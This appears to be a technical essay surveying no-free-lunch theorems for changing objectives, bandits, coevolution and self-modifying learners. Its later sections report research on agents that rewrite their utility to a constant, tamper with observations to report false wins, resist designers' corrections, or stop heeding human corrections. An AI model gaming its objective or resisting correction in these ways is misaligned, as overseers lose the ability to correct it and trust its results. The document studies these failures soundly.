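In Theorem 2 the map can change at every step, so knowing one change doesn't help predict the next. Many real changes are more regular. For example, the seasons follow the same cycle each year, and a machine part may wear at a steady rate. Wolpert and Macready mention the case where the same map acts at every step, but leave it outside their paper's scope.

Theorem 2 does not carry over to this case as it stands. Suppose, for example, that f₁ is 001 and that a single bijection, drawn at random from the 40,320, acts before every query after the first. With probability 1/8 it maps 001 to itself, so f₃ is 001. With probability 1/8 it swaps 001 with another function, so f₃ is 001 again. Thus f₃ is 001 with probability 1/4 and each of the other seven functions with probability 3/28. A third query at point 3 therefore returns 1 with probability 4/7, but a third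 query at point 1 does so with probability only 3/7. The query orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 no longer give the same distribution of values, even when the first value is left out.

The equality holds again if we also average over all initial functions. For any point the algorithm has not yet queried, we can swap 0 and 1 at that point in every function. This pairs each combination of initial function and bijection with another that produces the same history but the opposite value at that point. The next value is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the algorithm has seen.

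Wolpert (2012), in *What the No Free Lunch Theorems Really Mean*, writes that his general framework extends "in a straightforward way" to objectives that vary over time, but he doesn't work out the extension. Alza, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) examine when algorithms that adapt to a change have no advantage on a dynamic problem, and recommend that experimenters check for this. Their question is more practical and concerns particular problems and algorithms rather than an average over all dynamics.

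### A known shift gives a free lunch

Two algorithms can perform equally well on average over all dynamics and still differ greatly under one particular dynamic. Wolpert and Macready give the example of a shift, in which f(x) becomes f(x − 1) at each step and the value at the last point moves to the first. With three points, the values at points 1, 2 and 3 move to points 2, 3 and 1 before each new query.

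The following table shows what happens when the initial function is 001.

| Query | Current function | Order 1, 2, 3 sees | Order 1, 3, 2 sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 0 at point 1 | 0 at point 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 at point 2 | 0 at point 3 |
| 3 | 010 | 0 at point 3 | 1 at point 2 |

A search in the order 1, 2, 3 moves with the shift, so it samples the value that began at point 1 three times. It finds a 1 only if f₁ has a 1 at point 1, as four of the eight functions do. A search in the order 1, 3, 2 moves against the shift and samples all three original values, so it finds a 1 on every function except 000, or seven of the eight. This is a free lunch under scheme 1, even though the shift is a bijection and the average runs over all eight initial functions.

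Under scheme 2 the two orders tie, because after three queries each has visited every point of the current function. But an adaptive algorithm can still gain from knowing the shift. Suppose it makes two queries and wants at least one of the points it visited to hold a 1 in the current function. It starts at point 1. If it sees a 1, it goes to point 2, where the shift has moved that 1. If it sees a 0, it goes to point 3, whose value it has not seen. It succeeds on seven functions, whereas any fixed order of two different points succeeds on six.

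The advantage comes from knowing which way the values move. If the shift goes the other way, the order 1, 2, 3 finds a 1 on seven functions and the order 1, 3, 2 does so on four. Someone who thinks both directions are equally likely has no reason to prefer either order.

A better plan is to query point 1 three times, which returns all three original values whichever way they move, but Wolpert and Macready's definition of an algorithm rules this out. When the objective changes, unlike in a static problem, returning to a point already queried may be the most useful thing to do.

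### Limits that depend on the amount of change

Theorem 2 averages over worlds that draw a new objective before every query, but most changing problems are much less erratic. The theory of multi-armed bandits grades their difficulty by how much the objective changes. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses one of K slot machines, or arms, in each of N rounds and sees only the reward of the chosen arm. Each arm corresponds to a candidate solution. Unlike in the no-free-lunch setting, the gambler can return to an arm, the rewards are usually noisy, and the goal is to maximize the total reward rather than find the best single value.

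Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the expected rewards change at any time but limit the total change. Write μₜᵏ for the expected reward of arm k in round t, a number between 0 and 1. The limit is

Σₜ maxₖ |μₜᵏ − μₜ₊₁ᵏ| ≤ V,

where the sum runs over t from 1 to N − 1. In each round, only the arm that changes most counts. V is called the variation budget, and the world can spend it in a few large jumps or in many small steps.

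Besbes and colleagues measure performance by regret, the difference between the gambler's expected total reward and that of an oracle that picks the best arm in every round. Many earlier studies compared the gambler with the best single arm, which can be a very weak standard. For example, if three arms have rewards 0, 0 and 1, and these rewards shift one place each round, any single arm gives a reward of 1 in a third of the rounds, while the oracle gets 1 in every round.

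Their main result is that the smallest worst-case regret any policy can guarantee grows as

(K V)^(1/3) N^(2/3),

up to a constant and a factor that is logarithmic in the number of arms. A policy here is any rule from past rewards, and possibly random numbers, to the next arm. This covers a self-modifying program that always returns a choice, so rewriting its code cannot improve on this rate.

The lower bound comes from averaging over a set of hard problems. Besbes and colleagues divide the rounds into batches of length L. In each batch, one arm, chosen at random, has an expected reward of 1/2 + ε, and the others have 1/2. Their illustration uses 64 rounds in four batches, with ε = 1/4.

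1. Distinguishing a gap of ε from noise takes about 1/ε² rounds. If ε is about 1/√L, no policy can reliably find the good arm before the batch ends.
2. Every policy then loses about εL, or √L, in each batch. What it has learned is no help in the next batch, because the new good arm is drawn independently.
3. Over all N/L batches, the loss is about N/√L. Shorter batches make this larger, but they also use up the variation budget faster, since each new batch can cost ε.
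4. The shortest batches that the budget allows have length of about (N/V)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about V^(1/3) N^(2/3). Keeping track of the number of arms adds the factor K^(1/3).

Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result concerns an average, but it sets a bound that no policy can beat and allows some policies to do much worse than others.

If V stays fixed as N grows, the regret per round falls towards zero. Ignoring the constant factor, two arms and a budget of V = 4 give a regret of 200 over a thousand rounds and 20,000 over a million, or 0.2 and 0.02 per round. If V grows in proportion to N^β, the regret grows as N^((2+β)/3), so the regret per round still falls towards zero if β is less than 1.

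But if V grows linearly with N, so does regret, and no policy can guarantee an average loss that shrinks to zero. Theorem 2's average over all dynamics is an extreme case. In the three-point problem, the function changes before a query with probability 7/8, so the variation grows by 7/8 per query on average. The oracle finds a 1 with probability 7/8 and any other algorithm with probability 1/2. The expected loss is therefore 3/8 per query from the second query on, however long the algorithm has been learning.

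A gambler can still do well on some problems with a linear budget, because the bound concerns the worst case. The variation budget measures how much the objective changes, but not how predictable the changes are. For example, the shifting function 001 has a variation of 1 in every step, but a gambler who knows about the shift can stay at point 1 until a 1 arrives and then move with it, losing at most two rewards however many rounds follow.

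### Remembering and forgetting

Even with a fixed budget, the problem is harder than a stationary one. When expected rewards never change, good policies have regret of order √N, or log N if the arms are clearly separated. Policies designed for a best arm that changes only a fixed number of times can also achieve regret of order √N. The N^(2/3) rate arises because a fixed budget allows more and smaller changes as N grows.

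Besbes and colleagues attribute the extra loss to a conflict between remembering and forgetting. Old observations reduce the effect of noise, but they may describe rewards that have since changed. Their policy, Rexp3, runs a standard bandit algorithm that favours arms with good records while still trying the others, and erases all records at regular intervals. A larger V allows the rewards to change more, so the intervals are shorter. Rexp3 achieves the optimal rate up to the logarithmic factor.

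Besbes and colleagues also tested Rexp3 on two arms whose expected rewards rose and fell in opposite directions, repeating each case 20,000 times with up to 40,000 rounds per run. With V fixed at 3, regret grew roughly as N^0.70, close to the predicted exponent of 0.67. When V grew as 3N^β, the estimated exponent rose from 0.76 at β = 0.1 to 1.00 at β = 0.9. They take this as support for the theory. The results support the predicted trend better than the exact exponents, since every estimate is above the predicted value, for example 0.92 instead of 0.83 at β = 0.5. The theory bounds regret only up to a constant, so estimates from runs of this length do not contradict it.

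Instead of periodically erasing all its data, an algorithm can use a sliding window of recent observations or gradually discount older ones. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that all three methods achieve the optimal order of regret when applied to upper-confidence-bound policies, which choose the arm with the highest plausible reward given the data so far.

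### Noise, monitoring and unknown budgets

The rate found by Besbes and colleagues combines the cost of noise with the cost of checking whether other arms have improved. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, a recent preprint, separates the two. Let Q be a limit on the total reward variance, counting only the noisiest arm in each round. For a policy that knows Q and V, the best worst-case regret is, within one logarithmic factor, the smaller of N and

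K + √(KQ) + (KQVN)^(1/3) + √(KN) · min(V, √V).

The first term is the reward lost by trying each arm, and √(KQ) is the loss from estimating fixed rewards from noisy data. The term with the cube root is the loss from estimating noisy rewards that drift, and the last term is the loss from monitoring. With four arms, a million rounds and V = 1, the drift term is 10,000 at the highest possible variance and zero without noise. The monitoring term is 2,000 in both cases. Change therefore causes losses even when observations are perfectly accurate, because an arm can improve while the algorithm isn't trying it.

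A small budget V reduces the reward lost to monitoring. Suppose there is no noise and the policy tries every arm once. No expected reward can move by more than V in total, so an arm that starts more than 2V below the best observed reward can never become the best, and the policy can drop it permanently. Each remaining arm is never more than 4V below the best, so checking it occasionally loses little reward. When V is below 1, the loss from monitoring is therefore proportional to V instead of √V.

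This filter is safe only if the policy is given a valid limit on the change, which may not be available in practice. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) considers policies for an unknown budget. In its simulations with a budget that grows as N^(1/3), an algorithm called BOB had much lower regret than a sliding-window policy, although the regret of each grew at roughly its predicted rate.

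Zhang shows that not knowing the budget unavoidably increases a policy's losses in at least one simple family of noise-free problems. In these problems, one arm is the best at the start, and at most one of the others later improves enough to overtake it. A policy that checks the others often will notice an improvement quickly, but it wastes those checks if nothing changes. For example, suppose there are four other arms, each check loses 0.5, and the policy may lose no more than 20 over 10,000 rounds if nothing changes. It can then make at most 40 checks, or ten for each arm. An improvement may go unnoticed for about a thousand rounds, and if the policy also loses 0.5 in each of those rounds, it loses about 500.

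Therefore, no single policy can match, for every budget, the policies that are given the budget in advance. In the worst case, its regret is larger by a factor of order (N/K)^(1/4), which is about ten for 10,000 rounds per arm, ignoring the constant. Zhang leaves open how often, in general, a policy should check the other arms when noise is low and the budget is unknown.

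## Objectives the agent influences or rewrites

The theorem for changing objectives assumes that the changes don't depend on what the agent does, but this is often false. In a game, the scoring rule stays fixed, but the value of a strategy depends on how the opponent responds to it. An agent with access to its own code could go further and replace its objective with an easier one. The scoring rule itself then changes, and someone has to decide which version to use to evaluate the agent.

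### Training a champion by self-play

Coevolution is a form of search that scores candidates against one another instead of with a fixed objective function. In self-play, one version of coevolution, players compete in training games to produce a champion, which then faces an antagonist that the designers do not control. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (Wolpert and Macready, 2005) shows that some training methods are better than others on average over all possible games.

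To get this result they generalise their original framework. The value of a candidate may now be a probability distribution, which brings in bandit problems, and the score may depend on the objective function itself as well as on the history. In self-play, a candidate is a pair (x, y), where x is a complete strategy for the player and y is a complete strategy for the opponent. The function f(x, y) gives the player's payoff, and each training game is one query. After m games, a selection rule uses the history to pick a champion x*. The champion's score is

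C = min_y f(x*, y),

which is its payoff against the reply that hurts it most.

In the original theorem, the values in the history determine the score. Here the score can also depend on games that were never played, because the antagonist may choose a reply that did not occur in training. Wolpert and Macready identify this dependence on f as the reason the equality can fail.

Their smallest example has two strategies, two replies to each, and payoffs of 1/2 or 1, which makes 16 possible payoff functions. A strategy is safe if it earns 1 against both replies. There is time for two training games, after which the selection rule picks the strategy with the highest expected worst-case payoff, given the results. One plan plays strategy 1 against both replies, and another plays each strategy once against the first reply. Counting over the 16 functions gives the following results.

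| Training games | Functions on which the champion is safe | Average worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 16 | 20/32 |
| Each strategy against the first reply | 6 of 16 | 22/32 |
| Strategy 1 against both replies | 7 of 16 | 23/32 |

The plan that tests strategy 1 fully ends with a safe strategy on seven of the sixteen functions. Strategy 1 is safe on four, and on the other twelve the plan switches to strategy 2, which is safe on three. The plan that tries each strategy once gets at least one payoff of 1 on twelve functions, but the strategy it then picks still has an untested reply and is safe on only six.

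Under either plan, each of the four possible pairs of results comes from four functions, so both plans yield the same payoffs equally often, as the original theorem requires. The plans differ in what their results imply about the score. Two payoffs of 1 prove that strategy 1 is safe if both came from it, but if they came from different strategies, they don't establish whether either one is safe.

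Wolpert and Macready say the free lunch arises because a uniform average over f is not a uniform average over worst-case payoffs. In the example, neither strategy is safe for nine of the functions, only strategy 1 is safe for three, only strategy 2 for three, and both for one. This explanation is incomplete because relabelling the strategies leaves that distribution unchanged, so it is still block uniform. If each query revealed a strategy's worst-case payoff, every algorithm would tie. The free lunch also requires each game to reveal only part of what determines the score. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, likewise distinguishes full queries from partial ones, and therefore regards coevolution as a degraded form of ordinary search.

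### How large the advantage is

Wolpert and Macready also work out the averages for larger games, with l strategies, l replies to each, l training games, and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1. A champion chosen without any training has an average worst-case payoff of 1/(l + 1). Testing one strategy against every reply raises this to

(1/(l + 1)) · [1 + (l/(l + 1))^(l+1)].

Testing every strategy against one reply gives almost exactly 1/l when l is large. With ten strategies, the average is about 0.091 with no training, 0.123 with full testing and 0.100 with each strategy tested once. As l grows, the advantage of full testing over no training approaches 37 per cent, while the advantage of testing each strategy once shrinks towards zero.

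The paper also claims that some self-play algorithms are superior to others on every problem. In the two-strategy example, full testing is never worse, because it finds a safe strategy whenever there is one. But in Wolpert and Macready's own simulations of the larger games, full testing does at least as well as the other plan on only about 62 to 74 per cent of payoff functions, depending on the number of strategies. The free lunch in those games is a difference in average performance, which is enough for the no-free-lunch theorem to fail.

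Training can also take fewer games if the algorithm drops strategies early. If a player knows that strategy 1 never earns less than 0.6, one game in which strategy 2 earns 0.5 is enough to rule out strategy 2. An algorithm that keeps testing strategy 2 wastes games, whatever the remaining payoffs are.

These results assume an antagonist that always finds the most damaging reply. Wolpert and Macready relax this assumption by letting the antagonist know only some of the payoffs. Suppose strategy 1 earned 1/2 in its only training game and strategy 2 earned 1. Choosing strategy 2 then beats choosing strategy 1 by 1/4 on average, whether the antagonist knows all four payoffs or only one. But in the two-strategy game, the gap between the two training plans disappears if the antagonist replies at random, with both plans giving an average payoff of 13/16. A score that depends on f therefore makes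 a free lunch possible but does not guarantee one.

### Which coevolutionary settings keep the theorem

Biological coevolution doesn't select a champion for a final contest. In Wolpert and Macready's model of it, the objective function represents the laws of nature. It takes all the players' current strategies and their previous shares of the population, and gives a probability distribution over their new shares. Biologists usually want to know how these shares change over time, and the history already contains them. The score then depends only on observed data, so the no-free-lunch theorem holds as long as no combination of strategies and shares recurs. Wolpert and Macready consider this no-repeat condition a reasonable approximation for real populations.

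Whether the no-free-lunch theorem applies depends more on the purpose of the search than on whether populations interact. If engineers use coevolution to design a light-sensing organ and can measure how well each design works, the theorem applies. If they want an organism that will probably survive a later upheaval in its ecosystem, the upheaval acts as the antagonist, and the theorem may not hold.

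In the master's thesis *Co-optimization*, Service (2008) proposes a general test for free lunches. It classifies problems by their solution concept, which defines what counts as a solution, such as the best worst-case payoff, the best expected payoff or a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For any given payoffs, the solution concept ranks some possible answers above others, and these rankings form a graph. Service marks an algorithm's answer on this graph. A solution concept has no free lunches if, for any two algorithms and any number of queries, one can pair off the payoff functions so that the first algorithm's marked graph on each function has the same shape as the second's on its partner. Every possible level of performance then occurs equally often for both algorithms.

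Service holds the selection rule fixed in this test because free lunches would otherwise be trivial. Even after the players have tried every combination of strategies, one rule could always pick a solution while another always avoided one. The test also depends on how finely the ranking separates the answers. Service notes that his ranking cannot express worst-case payoff, so a setting that passes his test could still have a free lunch when quality is measured that way.

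The thesis does not use the test to prove that any particular setting keeps the theorem. In *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, Service and Tauritz (2008) describe the question of which classes have free lunches as open and add a new example of a class that does. In *Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution*, Service and Tauritz (2009) proved that free lunches also exist for problems in which each test case counts as a separate goal. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Traditional methods run each candidate on all the tests, but an algorithm that can run them one at a time can stop once it has proof of whether one candidate dominates the other. For instance, if each candidate beats the other on some test, neither dominates, regardless of the remaining results. They give an algorithm that does better on average than every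 traditional method in this setting.

### An agent that replaces its objective

The payoff function stays fixed in all these games, but an agent that edits its own objective changes it. For example, suppose f is one of the eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points, and the aim is to find a point where f is 1. An agent queries point 1, replaces f with the function that is 1 everywhere, and stops. The table compares this agent with two that leave f unchanged.

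| Agent | Successes by the original objective | Successes by its final objective |
|---|---|---|
| Queries point 1 and stops | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Queries point 1, replaces f with the constant 1 and stops | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Queries all three points | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The editing agent succeeds every time and outperforms even a complete search when scored by the new objective, but it does only as well as any agent that makes a single query when scored by the old one.

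The agent succeeds less often by the original objective because it stops before querying points 2 and 3, not because of the edit. If it went on to query them, every reading would be 1 and would give it no information. It would still visit a point whose original value is 1 on seven of the eight functions, because a blind search does as well as any other on average over all functions.

Wolpert and Macready do not discuss such edits, but we can infer from their premises that Theorem 2, their theorem for changing objectives, does not cover this one. The theorem requires every change to be a bijection, but this edit is many-to-one because it turns all eight functions into 111.

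Allowing only bijective edits would not solve the problem. Suppose the agent queries point 1 and, if it sees a 0, swaps 0 and 1 at that point in the objective. The swap is a bijection on the eight functions, and so is leaving them unchanged. But the agent chooses between them based on what it sees, so point 1 always ends up holding a 1, and 000 and 100 both become 100. Theorem 2 averages over changes that ignore the history, so it does not cover an agent that edits in response to its observations.

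### Which agents would make the edit

Whether an agent would want to replace its objective depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways of evaluating it. In the paper's model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will use at the next step. The utility function serves as the objective and gives every history a value between 0 and 1. The agent adds up its utility over all future steps, multiplying the utility k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

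A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function and expects to keep acting as it does now, whatever edits it makes. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that an edited version of itself will act on the new utility function.

The eight functions illustrate the difference. Suppose an agent has queried point 1 and seen a 0, and would stop searching if its objective became the constant 1. Four functions remain possible, and continuing the search would find a 1 on three of them. If only final success counts, the agents evaluate their options as follows.

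| Agent | Value of keeping f | Value of the constant 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 3/4 | 1 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 3/4 | 3/4 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 3/4 | 0 | Keeps f |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, always choosing the constant utility 1 is optimal because it yields the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The ignorant agent assigns every edit the same value, so it may damage itself by accident. If the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal under the original utility function.

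Their main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would send the command and then have no reason to play well. A realistic agent would not send it, because it would foresee that its later self would no longer care about winning.

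Everitt and colleagues measure the performance of all three agents by the original utility function. The hedonistic agent does as well as any agent could by its own final utility function, so the ranking depends largely on the choice of measure. They concede that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because it maximizes exactly what they measure. Their more substantial result is that all of the realistic agent's optimal policies are safe. Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but ignorant agents also have such a policy, so its existence gives little protection.

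The theorem limits changes to the agent's behaviour more than changes to its utility function. A realistic agent could halve every utility, for example, because its later choices would be the same. It could also rewrite its code to run faster. Everitt and colleagues consider it an advantage that their agent needs no penalty for self-modification, since a penalty might block such improvements.

### Assumptions, earlier work and costs

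The proof for realistic agents assumes that the agent knows exactly what each edit would do, that it optimizes perfectly, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utilities depend on which edits it has made. Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any edit at any time, which they regard as the hardest case, and they name learning about the effects of edits as the next step for the theory. The guarantee covers the agent's actions only in situations that its own policy could lead to.

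The guarantee also doesn't cover tampering with observations. The chess agent could keep its utility function but alter the chessboard program to report wins. In the three-point case, an agent could still aim to find a 1 but make the oracle return 1 for every point.

Orseau and Ring had studied both problems earlier. According to Everitt and colleagues, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011) lets some actions replace the agent's program, and considers a way of evaluating the future that is equivalent to the realistic one. Their *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) models an agent that can change what it observes. A third paper, from 2012, lets the environment rewrite the agent. Everitt and Hutter treated tampering separately from self-modification in a 2016 companion paper.

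Keeping the original objective also causes problems, because expected utility under the original function is often not quite what the designers want. If the designers specified the objective wrongly and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If the agent is supposed to learn its utility function over time, it may prefer to freeze the current version, because its later self would otherwise pursue something else. It may also remove any rule that makes it explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

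### What an averaging result would have to hold fixed

When agents choose their own goals, the claim that all agents perform equally well on average has a definite meaning only if they are all scored by the same rule, chosen without reference to any of them. If each agent is scored by its own final objective instead, the averages differ, with eight successes for the editing agent and seven for the complete search, but the difference has nothing to do with skill at searching.

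Suppose instead that the score depends only on the original values of f at the points an agent has queried. An edit to the agent's goal is then just another change to its code, so the reduction to a fixed map still applies. Everitt and colleagues likewise do not count standard learning algorithms as self-modifying, because each follows a single map from histories to actions. The reduction works even if an edit corrupts later readings, provided each reading depends only on the original value at that point and on what came before. Every agent that keeps querying new points therefore gets the same average score over all functions, whatever goals it adopts.

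The original functions must also come from a block-uniform distribution that doesn't depend on the agent, and the score must not depend on values the agent never observed. Self-play violates the condition on the score even when nobody edits the objective.

Anyone who states an averaging result must also first decide which changes to f count as success. An agent that turns a 0 at point 1 into a 1 may have falsified a record, or it may have repaired a machine, as its users wanted. The theorem does not distinguish these cases, because both changes are the same map on the eight functions. If repairs count, the score has to use the current values of f, and an agent that can make repairs will outperform one that can only search.

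Even a fixed score may be the wrong one to optimize. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a computable model of agents that rewrite themselves to construct a series of rewrites, each of which raises a bounded test score but lowers the true score.

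## Learners that enlarge what they can learn

An agent's test score can differ from its true score whenever the test covers only some of the cases the agent will meet. Statistical learning theory studies this gap for learners that must label new examples after seeing a limited number of labelled ones. The number of examples a learner needs depends on how wide a range of rules it can choose from, and a learner that rewrites itself can widen that range.

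### Learning from examples

The learner receives m examples, each consisting of a point x and a label y. The i.i.d. assumption is that these examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution D. The learner uses them to produce a hypothesis, a rule that gives every point a label. The true risk of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new example from D. A spam filter that will mislabel 3 per cent of future messages, for instance, has a true risk of 0.03. The learner can compute only the empirical risk, the share of its own examples that the hypothesis mislabels.

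A hypothesis class is the set of rules a learner can choose from. For example, the class of thresholds on the whole numbers contains one rule for each number k, and that rule labels x with 1 if x ≥ k and with 0 otherwise.

A class H is distribution-free PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if some learner can get close to the best rule in H using a number of examples that does not depend on D. More exactly, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 there must be a sample size beyond which, whatever D is, the learner's hypothesis ĥ satisfies

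R(ĥ) ≤ inf R(h) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the true risk and the infimum runs over all h in H. Thresholds are learnable in this sense. If some threshold is perfect, a learner that sets its own threshold at the smallest point labelled 1 needs only 60 examples to get a true risk of at most 0.05 with probability 0.95.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the capacity of a class as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the point 3 as 1 and the point 5 as 0. The class of all eight two-label functions on three points has VC dimension 3. With two labels, a class is distribution-free PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

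### The no-free-lunch theorem for learning

Learning theory has its own no-free-lunch theorem. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) states it for two labels. For any learner and any m less than half the number of points in the domain, there is a distribution D for which some hypothesis has true risk 0, but the learner, given m examples from D, has a true risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a formal version that a computer can check.

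1. Choose 2m points and make them equally likely. There are 2^(2m) ways to label them.
2. With m examples, the learner misses at least m of the points. Of the labellings that agree with the sample, half give an unseen point a 1 and half give it a 0. This is so even if the learner has seen every other point, as *Understanding Machine Learning (II)*, a commentary on the textbook, explains.
3. Averaged over all labellings, the learner's expected risk is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
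4. At least one labelling gives an expected risk no lower than this average. Fix that labelling, which is itself a perfect hypothesis.
5. Let p be the probability that the risk is at least 1/8. Since the risk never exceeds 1, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. This can reach 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7.

On three equally likely points, a learner that has seen one label has an expected risk of at least 1/3, averaged over the eight functions. If it predicts 0 at every point it has not seen, it makes no errors on 000 but has a risk of 2/3 on 111.

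The theorem is a worst-case claim derived from an average. The first three steps of the proof are an averaging argument like the one for search, and the fourth picks a distribution that is bad for one particular learner, as in a diagonal result. The theorem also covers self-modifying learners, because each is still one fixed map from samples to hypotheses.

The theorem also explains why a class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable. For every m, the hypotheses in such a class can label some set of 2m points in every possible way, so the class contains the perfect hypothesis from step 4. This means no sample size is large enough for every distribution.

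### What a self-modifying learner can reach

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a learner that edits itself keeps its PAC learning guarantee. They divide possible edits into five kinds, or axes.

| Axis | Example of an edit | Effect on the available hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | A different optimiser or step size | None, unless the new settings change the class |
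| Representational | More features or a larger retrieval memory | Can enlarge the class |
| Architectural | More layers or different routing | Can enlarge the class through what the network can express |
| Substrate | A different machine or memory limit | Matters if it changes what the learner can compute or express |
| Metacognitive | A different rule for approving edits | Filters which classes the learner reaches |

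The agent in their model computes its utility from finite evidence, such as its fit to the sample. It makes an edit only if it can prove that the edit raises this utility immediately. Wang and colleagues define the policy-reachable envelope as the union of all hypothesis classes the agent could reach from its initial state under this rule. The envelope depends on the agent's policy, so it may be much smaller than the set of all hypotheses the agent's code could be rewritten to express.

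The main theorem is that distribution-free PAC learnability is preserved under self-modification if and only if the envelope, the union of all reachable classes, has finite VC dimension. An earlier version of the paper required only a common bound on the VC dimension of each reachable class, which is too weak. Suppose there is one class for each finite set of whole numbers, containing only the rule that labels the numbers in that set 1 and all others 0. Every class then has VC dimension 0, but an agent that picks its class after seeing the data can memorise any sample. The union of these classes has infinite VC dimension, and the revised theorem correctly bounds the VC dimension of the union.

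To prove that a finite bound K is sufficient, Wang and colleagues use a standard result called uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to logarithmic factors, the empirical and true risks of every hypothesis in the envelope differ by at most

c √((K + log(1/δ))/m),

where c is a constant. The bound holds for all these hypotheses at once, so it doesn't matter which edits the agent made or how the data influenced them. If the agent picks the rule with the lowest empirical risk in its final class, its true risk exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most twice this amount. Halving the excess takes about four times as many examples.

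The proof of the other direction uses the lower bounds associated with the no-free-lunch theorem. The number of examples a learner needs grows at least in proportion to the VC dimension, so if the envelope's VC dimension is infinite, no finite number is enough for all distributions.

This second half of the theorem compares the learner with the best rule in the whole envelope, so the learner can lose the guarantee and still be good at its original task. For example, a threshold learner could enlarge its class to include every function but still output its usual threshold whenever a threshold fits the sample perfectly. On problems where some threshold is perfect, it would predict as before and need no extra examples. The learner can get worse at its original task if it chooses arbitrarily among all the rules that fit, as the agent in the paper may do.

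### Polynomials of growing degree

Wang and colleagues illustrate the boundary with a learner that labels points between −1 and 1 as −1 or +1. Its rule is the sign of a polynomial of degree d, and the class of such rules has VC dimension d + 1. The learner can also switch between optimisers from a fixed menu, which changes how it searches the current class, but raising the degree by one changes the class itself.

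Any polynomial of degree d can be written as a polynomial of degree d + 1 with a leading coefficient of zero. Raising the degree therefore never worsens the best available fit, and under a smooth measure of fit it usually brings a slight improvement, so an agent that values fit to its sample has a reason to keep raising the degree.

Suppose the true rule is a threshold at 0, and noise has flipped 10 of 100 labels. If the flipped points are isolated, and none lies at either end or next to the threshold, the labels change 21 times from left to right. A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, so degree 1 is too low and a perfect fit needs degree 21. The resulting rule reproduces all ten wrong labels and mislabels new points close to them. With 1,000 examples and 100 such flips, a perfect fit needs degree 201. The VC dimension therefore grows with the data and has no upper limit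 unless the degree is capped.

An agent that values only fit has nothing more to gain on a fixed sample once its fit is perfect. To show that capacity can keep growing, Wang and colleagues assume that the utility function also rewards capacity, and that some edit always raises the VC dimension by at least one while fitting the current data. The agent then never runs out of edits that it can prove worthwhile. The reward for capacity is a strong assumption, and the boundary theorem doesn't depend on it.

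### The two-gate rule

As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept an edit only if it passes two tests. First, the new hypothesis's empirical risk on a separate validation sample must be at least 2ε + τ lower than the old one's, where ε bounds the difference between validation risk and true risk, and τ is a chosen margin. Second, the new hypothesis class must lie within a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K(m), a cap that may rise with the number of training examples.

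Suppose ε is 0.02, τ is 0.01, and the current hypothesis has a validation risk of 0.30. A new hypothesis must then have a validation risk of 0.25 or less. The old hypothesis has a true risk of at least 0.28 and the new one at most 0.27, so the edit lowers the true risk by at least τ. If the true risk starts at 0.30 and no rule in the capped family gets below 0.10, the agent can accept at most 20 edits, because each one lowers the true risk by at least 0.01.

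The first gate depends on the cap imposed by the second, because without it an agent could try so many hypotheses that one did well on the validation sample by chance. With the cap, a single ε covers every hypothesis the agent could submit, so the agent can reuse the validation sample. But this protection requires a lot of data. If the constant in the bound were 1, a cap of 10 and an ε of 0.02 at 95 per cent confidence would require about 32,500 validation examples.

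The agent must also be unable to remove the gates. Wang and colleagues require the approval rule either to be fixed or to change only in ways that preserve the cap. The cap must cover all kinds of edit together, because separate limits can fail when edits interact. For example, a polynomial has 11 coefficients if it has degree 1 in ten variables or degree 10 in one variable, but 184,756 if it has degree 10 in ten variables.

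Neither gate stops a learner from shrinking its class too far. A class with only one rule has VC dimension 0, so it satisfies any cap, but a learner confined to it cannot respond to new data. The guarantee compares the final hypothesis only with the best rule in the final class, so it does not exclude this outcome.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) address this problem in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They call an agent teachable if it can still learn from human corrections after any edit it is allowed to make to itself. An agent whose capacity outgrows the supply of corrections may fit each correction as a special case and otherwise behave as before. An agent that gives corrections less and less weight may stop responding to them while its ordinary performance stays high. They propose minimum levels of learnability in addition to the two gates. Their evidence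 is theoretical apart from a small synthetic study, and they do not claim to have validated their list of failures on deployed systems.

### The simulations

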